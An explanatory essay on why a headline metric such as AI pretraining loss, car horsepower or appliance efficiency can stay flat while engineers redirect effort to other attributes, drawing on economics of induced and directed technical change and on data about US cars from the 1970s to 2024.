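# Flat metrics and redirected engineering effort: from cars, aircraft and chips to AI pretraining loss

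## What it means for a metric to go flat while the technology improves

OpenAI released the language model GPT-4o in May 2024 and a successor, o3, eleven months later. Their pretraining loss, a closely watched measure of roughly the average error in predicting the next piece of a text, is almost the same, at 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.902 for o3. Yet o3 is far more capable. On a scale that the rival company Anthropic uses to combine many tests of ability, GPT-4o scores 127 and o3 scores 149, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to a later stage of training, which the loss figure does not cover.

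A metric goes flat when it stops improving from one generation of a product to the next. Sometimes the technology has reached its limit, as outsiders often conclude. In other cases engineers have switched to improving something that users or regulators want more, and the metric would improve again if they returned to it. Cars, airliners, ships, computer chips and cameras have all had periods when a metric went flat.

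A headline metric is the single number outsiders use to judge a technology's progress. For backpacking tents, it is weight, which shops print on the label. An attribute is any measurable property that users or regulators care about, such as a tent's weight, price, or resistance to tearing.

The trade-off frontier is the set of best combinations of attributes that anyone can build with the knowledge available at a given time. A tent maker already at the frontier can cut weight with this year's fabrics only by using thinner cloth, which tears sooner. This moves the tent along the frontier, because it gives up strength for lightness and takes no new knowledge. A new fibre that is both lighter and stronger shifts the frontier itself. The maker can then sell a lighter tent of the same strength or a stronger tent of the same weight. If it uses the whole gain for strength, the tent's weight stays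 the same, even though the tent is better and took research to develop.

Redirected effort means research, money or design choices that shift from the headline metric to another attribute, as when the tent maker moves its engineers from saving grams to making seams that last. A ceiling is a point beyond which even much more effort improves a metric little or not at all. Water in an open pan reaches a ceiling at about 100°C, where a bigger flame makes more steam but doesn't make the water hotter.

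### The S-curve

People who take a flat metric as a sign that a technology has reached its limit usually have the S-curve in mind, a graph that the management consultant Richard Foster popularised in the 1980s. It plots a technology's performance against the engineering effort put into it. Early effort yields little because nobody yet knows what works. As engineers learn, each further unit of effort improves performance more. Near the top, the returns shrink because the design is approaching a physical limit. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give examples of such limits, including the power of the wind for sailing ships and the transmission capability of copper wire.

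The horizontal axis of Foster's graph is effort, whereas most published charts of progress use the date. A technology that nobody is working on stays at a single point on Foster's graph, but on a dated chart it produces a horizontal line that looks just like the top of an S-curve. A flat stretch on a dated chart is therefore equally consistent with a technology close to its limit and with one halfway up the steep part of the curve whose engineers have left to work on something else.

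The choice of what to plot on the vertical axis matters too. A factory's tents may have stopped getting lighter in the same years that their durability was improving fastest. The MIT OpenCourseWare slides use the curve to raise questions, including "what performance measure should I plot?", and warn that it "is not a magic forecasting tool". So a flat curve for one attribute does not show that the technology has matured. It may not even show that the attribute has reached its limit, since Foster's limits apply to a particular design. Water in an open pan stops getting hotter once it boils, but a pressure cooker's sealed lid lets it reach about 120°C.

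### How developers make a language model and measure it

A developer begins with pretraining, which runs a very large body of text through a neural network and repeatedly adjusts the network to improve its predictions of the next token, a word or piece of a word. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the post in which OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss figures, describes this as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. The two are equivalent because a token to which the model assigned probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so better predictions make smaller files. Pachocki sees most other techniques in modern AI as ways to harness the intelligence that this simple process creates.

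The product of pretraining is a base model, and pretraining loss measures how well the base model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate": if that was 0.5, the loss on the word is −ln 0.5, or 0.69, and if it was only 0.1, the loss is 2.30. The pretraining loss is the average over all the tokens in the test text:

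L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. L is also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to the power L. A lower L is better. OpenAI's two models have losses of 0.904 and 0.902, which correspond to a typical probability (a geometric mean) of about 40.5% and 40.6% for the correct token.

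No model can reach zero loss on real text, because what people write is partly unpredictable. Loss must therefore have a floor, and nobody knows how far below today's values it lies. Loss also depends on the text used to measure it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, explains that OpenAI used a fixed set of material from its own codebase. Another company's loss on different text is not comparable with OpenAI's.

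A base model continues text and is a poor assistant until developers train it further, in stages called post-training. The most important stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries a task, a grader scores the result (for a programming task, the grader can run the code), and the training procedure makes the steps behind good scores more likely. According to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, models learn from RL to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest and harmless assistants, among other things. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. Developers compute the loss on the base model, before RL starts, so gains from RL cannot affect it.

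RL is also the main way to make a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, released in September 2024, were the first, and o3 belongs to the same line. These models need more inference compute, which is the computation used to run a model rather than train it. Each token requires another pass through the network, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens of working before a 100-token answer does about a hundred times as much computation as one that answers at once, and the user waits longer.

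Researchers use benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, to measure what a finished model can do. Once the best models all score near 100% on a benchmark, it no longer separates them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* addresses this by combining nearly 40 benchmarks into a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the underlying method, which estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. A model rates as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark rates as hard if capable models do badly on it. Two models can therefore be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

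An ECI score means nothing on its own, and Epoch AI advises readers to look only at differences between scores. When the index came out, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. By that crude conversion, the 22 points between GPT-4o (127) and o3 (149) would be a little over four doublings. Those two scores come from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index, which differs slightly from Epoch's own, where o3 scores 147.

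According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has climbed by 14 points a year since those first reasoning models appeared, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much of such a rise can happen at a constant loss, using models whose weights anyone can download. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, measured the loss of the base model under each, and fitted a linear function that predicts the ECI score from that loss and the release date. At a constant loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best models of this type improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress did not need a better base model. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to companies that keep their weights private, so it may not answer the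 question about OpenAI.

### What a flat line can mean

OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved between 2023 and late 2025. An outsider who knows only this can think of at least six histories that would explain it.

The metric may have gone flat because little improvement was still possible, even though the engineers kept trying and had enough money and sound ideas.

The labs may instead have redirected their effort. Raschka thinks so, calling pretraining in those years "not plateauing" but "boring", with most of the attention on RL and on the software that lets a model act as an agent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and the move to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. The timing is consistent with this, as Epoch AI's *AI capabilities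 progress has sped up* finds that a general acceleration in capabilities roughly coincides with the labs' growing focus on RL.

A flat metric is equally consistent with a ceiling that caused the redirection. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, a January 2025 draft, Caputo described growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall" and that companies were turning to reasoning to boost capabilities instead. On this account, effort moved because the old direction had stopped producing gains. This explanation is the hardest for an observer to rule out, because the signs of redirection, such as new teams, new products and executives talking about something else, look the same whether or not the old direction could still have produced gains.

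A shortage of inputs is a more ordinary explanation. The engineers know what to do next but lack the chips, electricity, data or money to do it. The metric stays flat, as it would if it had reached a ceiling, then moves again when the shortage ends, for example when a new data centre opens.

There may also have been failed attempts. A company can spend most of a year on a large training run, ruin it with a bad design choice and never release the result. Outsiders then see no new point on the chart and may assume nobody tried. A few failures are weak evidence of a ceiling, because the next attempt may avoid the mistake. A long series of failures by different teams using different methods would be much stronger evidence.

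Finally, the metric may look flat because of a fault in the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact, and that OpenAI acknowledges it used little held-out text. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's suspicion but describes one way it could be true. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, so the average loss per token can stay level while the model improves, unless someone corrects for the change. This could hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it cannot explain why GPT-4o and o3 have nearly equal losses, since they share the newer tokenizer. The rising number can be faulty too, because developers who tune their models to the popular benchmarks will push up any index made up of them.

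Several of these can be true at the same time. For example, a company that is short of chips has a good reason to put its researchers on work that needs fewer of them.

OpenAI's loss is no longer flat. Cotra and Denain calculate that it has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, so the old level was not a physical limit. It is unclear from this whether OpenAI's engineers could have achieved the fall two years earlier by trying harder, or whether they first needed a method or an amount of computing power that did not exist in 2024. More generally, what can an observer of a flat metric infer about what would have happened if the engineers had kept trying to improve it? Older technologies are a good place to start, because many of their flat stretches ended long ago and their makers left records of what they were working on instead.

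## How producers divide effort between competing attributes

A producer stops improving a metric when other work pays better. For example, a tent maker might have one engineer free for a month. Work on the fabric would make each tent 20 grams lighter, and buyers will pay 50 cents for each gram saved, so the work is worth $10 per tent. Work on the seams would make each tent last a year longer, which buyers value at $15. The maker puts the engineer on the seams, and the tent's weight stays the same.

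The general rule is that the next unit of effort goes to the attribute with the highest payoff, where

payoff = (value of a gain) × (gain per unit of effort)

Suppose a month's work on reducing a tent's weight used to be worth $20, more than a month's work on its seams. That payoff could have halved to $10 because the easy savings ran out and a month's work now saves 20 grams instead of 40. It could also have halved because buyers who paid 50 cents for each gram saved now pay 25. The chart of tent weights goes flat in both cases. It would also go flat with the payoff still at $20 if a new sewing machine made a month's work on the seams worth $25.

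### How one rate of progress can give a flat or a steep line

Cars have two attributes that compete directly, because a more powerful engine usually burns more fuel. A simple model of their trade-off frontier is

ln(economy) = T − a ln(power)

Here economy is in miles per gallon, power is in horsepower, T is accumulated knowledge and a measures how much economy the maker gives up for power. If a is 0.3, 10% more power lowers the car's fuel economy by about 3%. *Automobiles on Steroids* (Knittel, 2011) estimated a similar trade-off for American cars. Changing the power while T stays fixed moves the car along the frontier, and a rise in T shifts the frontier.

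Suppose that T grows just fast enough to improve economy by 2% a year at constant power. Over 20 years it rises by 20 × ln 1.02, or 0.396. A maker that starts with a car of 100 horsepower and 25 miles per gallon could then build any of these:

| Choice | Power after 20 years | Economy after 20 years | Change in economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold power constant | 100 hp | 37 mpg | +49% |
| Double the power | 200 hp | 30 mpg | +21% |
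| Hold economy constant | 374 hp | 25 mpg | none |
| Raise power fivefold | 500 hp | 23 mpg | −8% |

All four cars represent the same amount of progress. Someone who tracked only fuel economy would see a steady rise if the maker held power constant, and a flat line if the maker used the whole gain to increase power, in which case power would grow about 3.7 times. Power grows this much because adding it reduces fuel economy relatively little. With a at 0.3, each 1% of progress allows about 3.3% more power.

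An observer with figures for both attributes and an estimate of a can calculate T, which equals ln(economy) + a ln(power). If economy and power are both flat, T is flat too, unless the progress went into something the model leaves out, such as safety.

Firms choose what to research as well as how to use what their engineers discover, and a team that studies powerful engines may learn little about economical ones. The model leaves out the choice of research, because T grows by the same amount whatever the maker wants. Most theories of why effort moves between attributes are about that choice.

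### Input prices

In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the economist John Hicks argued that when one input becomes more expensive relative to others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. The higher price makes each saving worth more. For example, if the price of fuel doubles, a furnace that burns 10% less fuel saves its owner twice as much money.

Acemoglu (2014), in *Localized and Biased Technologies*, describes how economists made the idea precise in the 1960s. Charles Kennedy proposed an "innovation possibilities frontier", on which a firm can make faster progress in saving labour only by accepting slower progress in saving some other input, Z. The firm picks the point on this frontier with the highest value of

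R = (1 − s) × g_L + s × g_Z

where g_L and g_Z are the rates of progress in saving labour and Z, and s is the share of Z in total costs. If Z makes up 30% of costs, an extra point of progress in saving Z cuts costs by 0.3%, against 0.7% for labour. When s rises, research shifts towards saving Z.

Paul Samuelson and William Nordhaus objected that the theory gives firms an odd goal, since a business wants profit rather than the fastest current fall in costs. Putting profit into the equations doesn't work either, because a firm that doubled both its inputs and the productivity of each would quadruple its output. Growing would always raise profit, so the problem would have no solution.

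Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change avoids this by separating inventors from the firms that use their inventions. Inventors hold monopolies on the machines they design and develop more of whichever technology is more profitable (Acemoglu 2009, *Economic Growth Lecture 12*). *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu 2002) identifies two forces that determine the profit: a price effect, which favours inventions for scarce inputs because their products sell for more, and a market size effect, which favours inventions for abundant inputs because more people will use them.

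Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily users replace one input with another when relative prices change. In the version with two inputs, if the elasticity is below 1, scarcity leads inventors to make the scarce input more productive. If it is above 1, users switch to the abundant input and inventors work on that input instead. Hicks's claim is therefore true only of inputs that are hard to replace.

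Producers seem to put more effort into saving energy when its price rises. *Energy-Saving Technical Change* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2012) used American data from 1949 to 2009 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between fossil energy and a combination of capital and labour. The estimate was 0.004, so businesses can hardly replace fuel with machines or workers within a single year. By the paper's calculation, energy-saving technology grew by 0.15% a year until the oil shock of 1973 and by 2.44% a year afterwards. The growth rate also followed later price movements. It was 3.69% a year up to 1981, 1.80% while fuel became cheaper between 1982 and 1998, and 2.35% once the price was climbing again.

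When the trend growth of technology that saves capital and labour was one percentage point higher, the trend growth of energy-saving technology was 1.23 points lower. Hassler and colleagues explain this with a model in which a fixed amount of research is split between saving energy and saving capital and labour. On this account, redirected research would partly explain the slowdown in American productivity in the 1970s. A later version, *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021), adds that such research makes energy much easier to replace in the long run than within a year.

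This is good evidence that effort moved, but the measure is crude. Because the elasticity is so close to zero, "energy-saving technology" is little more than GDP per unit of fossil fuel, which would also rise if an economy moved from steel to services or from coal to nuclear power. In addition, the slowdown in the other kind of technology began around 1970, slightly before the oil shock. Känzig (2024) also finds that energy price shocks stimulate energy-saving innovation and crowd out other innovation, but concludes that the main source of energy-saving progress was sudden gains in efficiency separate from the price shocks.

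Evidence on individual products avoids some of these problems. In *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, Newell, Jaffe and Stavins collected data on 735 room air conditioners, 275 central air conditioners and 415 gas water heaters, mostly from Sears catalogues between 1958 and 1993. For each product type, they estimated how the cost of making a model depended on its energy use and capacity, and how that relationship changed over time. This let them distinguish general progress from progress that made efficiency cheaper relative to other features, and both from changes in which models firms chose to make among those they already knew how to make.

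Between 1960 and 1980, the average room air conditioner became much cheaper but only slightly more efficient. Over the next ten years, its efficiency rose sharply while its price fell only slightly. Efficiency figures alone would show little progress in the first two decades, although makers were improving the product throughout.

Newell and colleagues found no clear effect of energy prices on the overall pace of innovation. Prices did affect its direction for room air conditioners and, less certainly, for central ones, but not for water heaters. They also changed which of the feasible models firms sold. In a simulation of 1973 to 1993, room air conditioners became 30% more efficient, and changes in energy prices accounted for 28% of that improvement. About 43% of it would have happened without any change in prices or regulations. The main objection to induced innovation as a complete explanation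 is that although prices redirect effort, much of the progress in an attribute may have other causes.

### Regulation

When a product must meet a minimum legal standard, the last improvement it needs to comply is worth the product's entire sales, because the firm can't legally sell it otherwise. Any further improvement is worth only what buyers will pay for it. A regulated metric should therefore improve until products comply and then stay flat until the next standard, even if engineers could easily take it further.

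In the same simulation, efficiency standards accounted for 24% of the improvement in room air conditioners and 68% of the improvement in water heaters. Without changes in standards or energy prices, water heaters would have become about 1% less efficient over the 20 years.

Regulators can also make an improvement more valuable to manufacturers by making it visible, since a manufacturer gains little from saving electricity if customers can't tell which models use less. From 1980, American makers of room air conditioners had to label their products with energy information. Newell and colleagues found essentially no relation between electricity prices and the efficiency of the models on sale before the labels, though this estimate is imprecise. Afterwards, a 10% rise in electricity prices increased efficiency by very roughly the amount their theory predicts when buyers are well informed.

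This evidence is hard to interpret because standards tend to arrive together with other changes. For example, Knittel finds that cars progressed fastest in the early 1980s, when fuel economy standards coincided with high petrol prices. Newell and colleagues represented the appliance standards by a marker for the years in which they were taking effect, and warn that it could reflect anything else that happened in those years. A government may also choose a standard that the industry was about to meet anyway.

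### Users who no longer value more

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) that companies usually improve their products faster than customers can use the improvements. Performance on the established attribute eventually exceeds what most buyers need, a condition he called performance oversupply. Buyers then choose products by some other attribute, and a rival with a simpler or cheaper product can take the market even if that product performs worse on the old measure.

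Christensen developed the theory from the history of computer disk drives. By 1988, according to Summarist's *Performance Provided, Market Demand, and the Product Life Cycle*, 3.5-inch drives could store enough for a desktop computer. Buyers began to care more about a drive's physical size than its capacity, and bought the smaller drives even though they cost more than 5.25-inch ones. Manufacturers later competed on reliability. The consultancy Windermere Associates proposed a general sequence in which buyers first want a product to do its job, then to be reliable, then convenient, and finally cheap.

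The most direct test of the theory counts against it. For *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, two researchers consulted at least one expert on each of 77 cases that Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor had used as examples. To avoid leading the experts, they didn't mention the theory until the end of each conversation. In 60 cases (78%), the experts did not think that established companies had exceeded their customers' needs or were likely to. Only seven cases fitted all four of the theory's main elements.

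Many of the 77 cases, such as community colleges and department stores, have no obvious headline metric, so the count may be weak evidence about processors or cameras. But the experts thought overshoot was uncommon in computing too, because users found new things to do with better machines. When local networks became faster, people used the extra bandwidth. Apple put a powerful processor in the first Macintosh to run a graphical interface, which made the computer easier for beginners. Christensen also misjudged the disk drive industry itself. He expected makers that stayed with 2.5-inch drives to lose out to makers of 1.8-inch ones, but the 1.8-inch drives disappeared instead.

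The allocation rule doesn't require overshoot. Buyers may still want a faster processor but value the next 10% of speed less than an extra hour of battery life, which is enough reason for producers to move engineers to battery life. The experts' answers are evidence against Christensen's claim that users stop needing further improvement, but they don't rule out the weaker claim that users come to value it less than improvement in another attribute. The answers also suggest that such a shift can reverse, since a new use can make the old attribute valuable again.

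### Rising cost of further gains

Producers also shift effort away from an attribute when it becomes harder to improve, as it does near the top of Foster's S-curve. Newell and colleagues measured a close proxy for this difficulty, the extra cost of building a more efficient appliance. In 1975, cutting energy use by 10% added about 4% to the cost of a room air conditioner, 12% to that of a central one and 40% to that of a gas water heater. When energy prices rise, a maker has much less reason to improve efficiency if doing so adds 40% to its costs, and water heaters improved the least of the three.

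The high cost of improving an attribute can result from a producer's earlier choices. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1969 that progress is local. As Acemoglu explains, they thought that firms get better at the techniques they use, and at similar ones, while unused techniques stay as they were. A tent maker that has spent five years on seams will be good at seams. Unless something it learned from seams also helps with saving weight, saving weight may look expensive partly because nobody there has practised it. In that case, the firm's earlier move to seams helped create the high cost that now discourages it from going back.

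Diminishing returns also make it hard to tell whether a metric has gone flat because effort was redirected or because it is near a ceiling. Suppose the tent maker's first month of work on weight saves 40 grams, the second saves 20, and each later month saves half as much as the one before. The total saving gets closer to 80 grams but never reaches it, so 80 grams is the ceiling. At 50 cents a gram, the first month is worth $20 and the second $10. Since a month of work on the seams is worth $15, the maker switches to the seams after one month, when the tent is 40 grams lighter and half of the possible saving remains.

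The maker stopped both because work on seams paid better and because saving weight had become harder. As a metric nears its limit, raising the reward for it produces less improvement. If buyers paid $4 a gram, the maker would continue for four months and save 75 grams. At $32 a gram, it would continue for seven months, but the extra three months would save less than 5 more grams.

The competing accounts of AI pretraining can be reconciled in the same way. Caputo's view that pretraining was hitting a wall and Raschka's view that it had merely become boring could both describe a company for which further cuts in loss had become expensive while gains from RL were still cheap. Judging how close such a company was to a ceiling would require knowing how much further the loss would have fallen had it spent several times as much on reducing it.

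## Cars: from horsepower to emissions, safety and fuel economy, and back

American carmakers gave up power in the 1970s and later got it back. The average new car or light truck in the United States had 137 horsepower in 1975, 102 in 1981 and 258 in 2024, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's latest Automotive Trends Report (EPA, 2026). The same companies had sold much more powerful engines ten years before 1981, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain that year's low figure. Fuel economy also stopped improving for a time. It peaked in 1987, fell slowly until 2004 and has mostly risen since.

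### The end of the horsepower wars

Detroit's carmakers began to sell cars on horsepower in the 1950s. Time's *The Horsepower Race* described Plymouth's new 200 hp engine for 1956 as a match for Ford's 202 hp one, while Chrysler and Lincoln had reached 285 hp. The American Automobile Association, a motorists' club, asked the carmakers to tone down the competition, and some state legislators discussed making speed governors compulsory.

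By the mid-1960s the strongest engines had become awkward to advertise. Chevrolet first quoted 450 hp for the largest engine in its 1966 Corvette, then restated it as 425, the figure for the smaller engine it replaced. Ate Up With Motor's *Understanding Gross Versus Net Horsepower Ratings* gives several reasons for such understatement. Drag-racing classes depended partly on advertised power, General Motors (GM) feared the safety lobby, and insurers had begun to impose prohibitive surcharges on very powerful cars or refuse to cover them. The surcharges made extra horsepower less valuable to buyers by raising the cost of owning the car. According to Consumer Guide, a 1971 advertisement for the Plymouth Road Runner, a muscle car, concentrated on how easy it was to insure.

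The Clean Air Act of 1970 changed car engines. It called for cuts of about 90% in carbon monoxide and unburned fuel from new cars by the 1975 model year, and a similar cut in nitrogen oxides for 1976, though the government later postponed the deadlines. Most carmakers came to rely on the catalytic converter, a device fitted in the exhaust. Lead ruins these converters, and refiners had added it to petrol since the 1920s to raise the fuel's octane rating, a measure of how well it resists igniting too early under pressure.

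An engine's compression ratio is the volume of a cylinder when the piston is at the bottom divided by the volume when it is at the top. A higher ratio gets more work out of the same fuel, but needs higher-octane fuel, which tolerates more pressure. GM lowered its ratios for 1971 so that its cars could run on low-lead or unleaded petrol. A post in *The '71-'72 Horsepower "Cliff", what happened?*, a thread on a Corvette restorers' forum, puts the cut at about two points on engines that had needed premium fuel. Emissions equipment, such as pumps that blew air into the exhaust, reduced power further.

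Safety rules had a less direct effect. Federal standards applied from the 1968 model year, and from 1973 new cars needed bumpers that could survive a low-speed collision. These rules added weight and took up engineers' time, but they didn't reduce an engine's rated power.

The oil embargo of October 1973 made petrol scarce and expensive. In 1975 Congress passed the Energy Policy and Conservation Act, which created the Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards. These set a minimum for the average fuel economy of all the cars a company sold, so a company could still sell inefficient cars if it sold enough efficient ones. The average 1975 car got about 13.5 miles per gallon, according to the Mackinac Center. The standard for passenger cars started at 18 in 1978 and reached 27.5 in 1985.

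### How much of the fall was real

Comparing advertised power before and after these events overstates the loss, because carmakers changed how they measured power. Until 1971 most of them advertised gross horsepower, the output of a bare engine on a test stand, with no muffler or alternator and with ideal ignition timing. They later switched to net horsepower, the output with the standard exhaust, accessories and timing. Neither figure accounts for power lost between the engine and the wheels. The Society of Automotive Engineers' *Engine Rating Code* (1971) set the test conditions for both.

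California forced the change with a law that allowed only net figures in advertisements and manuals from the 1972 model year. The makers adopted net ratings across the country. Because GM and Chrysler published both figures for 1971, it is possible to compare them for the same engine. The car news site Carscoops collected these examples:

| Engine | Gross hp | Net hp | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
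| Chevrolet Corvette, 350 cubic inch LT1 | 330 | 275 | −17% |
| Chrysler 426 Hemi | 425 | 350 | −18% |
| Chevrolet Corvette, 454 cubic inch LS5 | 365 | 285 | −22% |
| Dodge Charger, 318 cubic inch V8 | 230 | 155 | −33% |
| Cadillac Eldorado, 500 cubic inch V8 | 365 | 235 | −36% |

The new rating did not reduce the actual power of any of these engines. The gap between gross and net figures varies too much for a single factor to convert one to the other.

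Lower compression and the switch to net ratings both reduced the Eldorado's rated horsepower. Cadillac rated its engine at 400 gross hp in 1970 and 235 net hp after the switch, an apparent loss of 165 hp. The gross rating for 1971 was 365 hp, so lower compression accounts for 35 hp of the loss and the new method for the other 130 hp, almost four-fifths. Gross horsepower fell by about 9%, but the true loss may have been greater. Ate Up With Motor guesses that the 1970 engine would have had a net rating of 275 to 285 hp, which implies a fall of 15% to 18%.

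The larger real losses in power came later, when every rating was already net. Pontiac's strongest 455 cubic inch V8 fell from 310 hp in 1973 to 200 in 1976, a drop of 35%. The sharpest drop in advertised power, around 1971, was therefore mostly a change in measurement. Ate Up With Motor adds that the switch to net ratings suited the makers, because it hid the actual losses and let them signal to lawmakers that the horsepower race was over.

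The EPA's records start in 1975, after the American makers had changed to net ratings. These are averages for all new cars and light trucks, a category that includes pickups, vans and many sport utility vehicles (SUVs):

| Model year | Power (hp) | 0 to 60 mph (seconds) | Weight (lb) | Economy (mpg) | Light trucks' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 137 | – | 4,060 | 13.1 | 19% |
| 1980 | 104 | 15.6 | 3,228 | 19.2 | 17% |
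| 1990 | 135 | 11.5 | 3,426 | 21.2 | 30% |
| 2000 | 181 | 9.8 | 3,821 | 19.8 | 41% |
| 2010 | 214 | 8.8 | 4,001 | 22.6 | 37% |
| 2024 | 258 | 7.5 | 4,354 | 27.2 | 66% |

Average power passed its 1975 level in the early 1990s. *Musclecars, with all their power and glory, are coming back* (1991), an Associated Press story in The Daily Tar Heel, reported the return of powerful cars but also predicted that makers would promote many of their 1992 models on safety features such as air bags.

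Fuel economy stopped rising once the pressure on it eased, which fits the pattern expected of a regulated metric. The real price of petrol fell by 30% between 1980 and 2004, and the CAFE standard for cars did not rise between 1990 and the time Knittel was writing. Real-world fuel economy peaked at 22.0 mpg in 1987, two years after the car standard first reached 27.5 mpg on the more lenient official test.

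### What cars could have achieved

Someone looking only at fuel economy from 1987 to 2004 might have concluded that the petrol engine was close to its limit. Knittel's study is the best-known attempt to find out what engineers had achieved in the meantime. It covers nearly every model on sale in the United States from 1980 to 2006 that fell under the CAFE rules, with about 14,400 observations of cars and 12,600 of light trucks. The equation resembles the two-attribute model of power and economy, with more attributes:

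ln(mpg) = Tₜ + β₁ ln(weight) + β₂ ln(power) + β₃ ln(torque) + controls + error

Torque is the engine's twisting force, which matters most for towing. The preferred version controls for the manufacturer, whether the car has a manual gearbox and whether it runs on diesel. Tₜ is the year effect, a separate number for each model year. It measures how much further that year's cars went on a gallon than 1980 cars of the same weight, power and torque.

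For passenger cars, the estimates of β₁ and β₂ are −0.42 and −0.26, so a car that is 10% lighter gets about 4% more miles per gallon, and one with 10% less power gets nearly 3% more. Torque makes little difference to a car's fuel economy once the equation includes power. For light trucks, torque matters much more than power.

For cars, the year effects rise throughout the period, reaching at least 0.485 by 2006 in every main version of the equation. Knittel translates this into a 58% gain in fuel economy at constant weight, power and torque, and finds 59% for light trucks. (Taking e to the power of 0.485 gives slightly more, 62%.) The figure in the 2009 working paper was "nearly 50 percent", which is roughly what the year effects come to if the logarithms are read directly as percentages. In the raw data, too, a 150 hp car went about 12 miles further on a gallon in 2006 than one did in 1980.

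Actual fuel economy rose by only 15% over those 26 years. Knittel reports that it rose by less than 6.5% from 1980 to 2004, while the power of the average new passenger car rose by 80% and its weight by 12%.

The 6.5% figure is probably the average for cars and light trucks together. The paper describes it as the figure for passenger cars, but later gives a rise of 19.8% for cars and 15.7% for light trucks over the same years. Light trucks use more fuel, and their growth from about 20% of sales to over 51% held down the overall average even as both groups improved.

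Knittel's coefficients give a rough estimate of how much added power and weight held back fuel economy. An 80% rise in power lowers a car's fuel economy by about 14%, and a 12% rise in weight lowers it by about 5%. Together they would cut a potential gain of 60% to about 31%. The actual gain for cars was 19.8%, so power and weight explain much of the shortfall, and other changes, such as the decline of diesel cars and manual gearboxes, explain the rest. Buyers' move to light trucks then reduced the gain for the whole market.

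The same coefficients also apply, more loosely, to the years when makers were reducing power. Average fuel economy rose by 56% between 1975 and 1981, but the loss of power and weight would account for a rise of only about 19%. Much of the rest must have come from better technology, so the trade-off frontier was moving outwards even while cars were becoming smaller and slower.

### Redirection or slower progress?

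MacKenzie and Heywood (2015), in *Quantifying efficiency technology improvements in U.S. cars from 1975–2009*, estimate that technology could have cut the fuel consumption of new cars by 5% a year from 1975 to 1990 if acceleration, features and functionality had stayed at 1975 levels. Carmakers turned about 80% of that potential into actual fuel savings. From 1990 to 2009, the potential was 2.1% a year, and carmakers turned only 34% of it into savings.

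Multiplying the pace of progress by the share that went to saving fuel gives an actual improvement of about 4% a year in the first period and 0.7% in the second. The pace and the share each fell by 58%, so redirected effort explains only about half of the slowdown, and slower progress explains the rest.

The slower progress may have been a result of cheap fuel. Knittel found that passenger cars progressed by about 3.5% a year in the early 1980s, compared with an average of 1.87% over the whole period. Annual progress correlates with both the price of petrol and changes in the standards, though there are only 26 observations. At MIT, MacKenzie used compliance records to check whether progress was faster at the companies most tightly constrained by the standards, and found little or no difference. He cautions that this doesn't rule out an effect. There is stronger evidence that regulation changed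 how carmakers used new technology than that it made the technology arrive sooner.

### Problems with the method

Knittel's equation compares cars that differ in more than weight and power. In a preliminary draft of *Attribute Production and Technical Change in Automobiles*, Watten, Anderson and Helfand (2023) object that makers put costly new technology into large and powerful cars first, because their buyers will pay for it. For example, a 100 hp family car with a carburettor might do 30 mpg, and a 200 hp sports model with fuel injection 25 mpg. Doubling the power then seems to reduce fuel economy by 17%. If the sports model would have managed only 22 mpg with a carburettor, the real reduction is 27%, and fuel injection has hidden part of it.

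Knittel anticipated a problem of this kind and added car prices to the equation as a stand-in for spending on technology. This lowered the 2006 year effect for passenger cars only slightly, from 0.511 to between 0.483 and 0.500. Watten and colleagues reply that prices also reflect features such as luxury trim, so they are a poor guide to what a maker spent on the engine and transmission. They use petrol prices and data on households' purchases instead, and conclude that power and size reduce fuel economy more than Knittel's method suggests and that technology improved faster. If they are right, carmakers passed up even more fuel economy than Knittel estimated.

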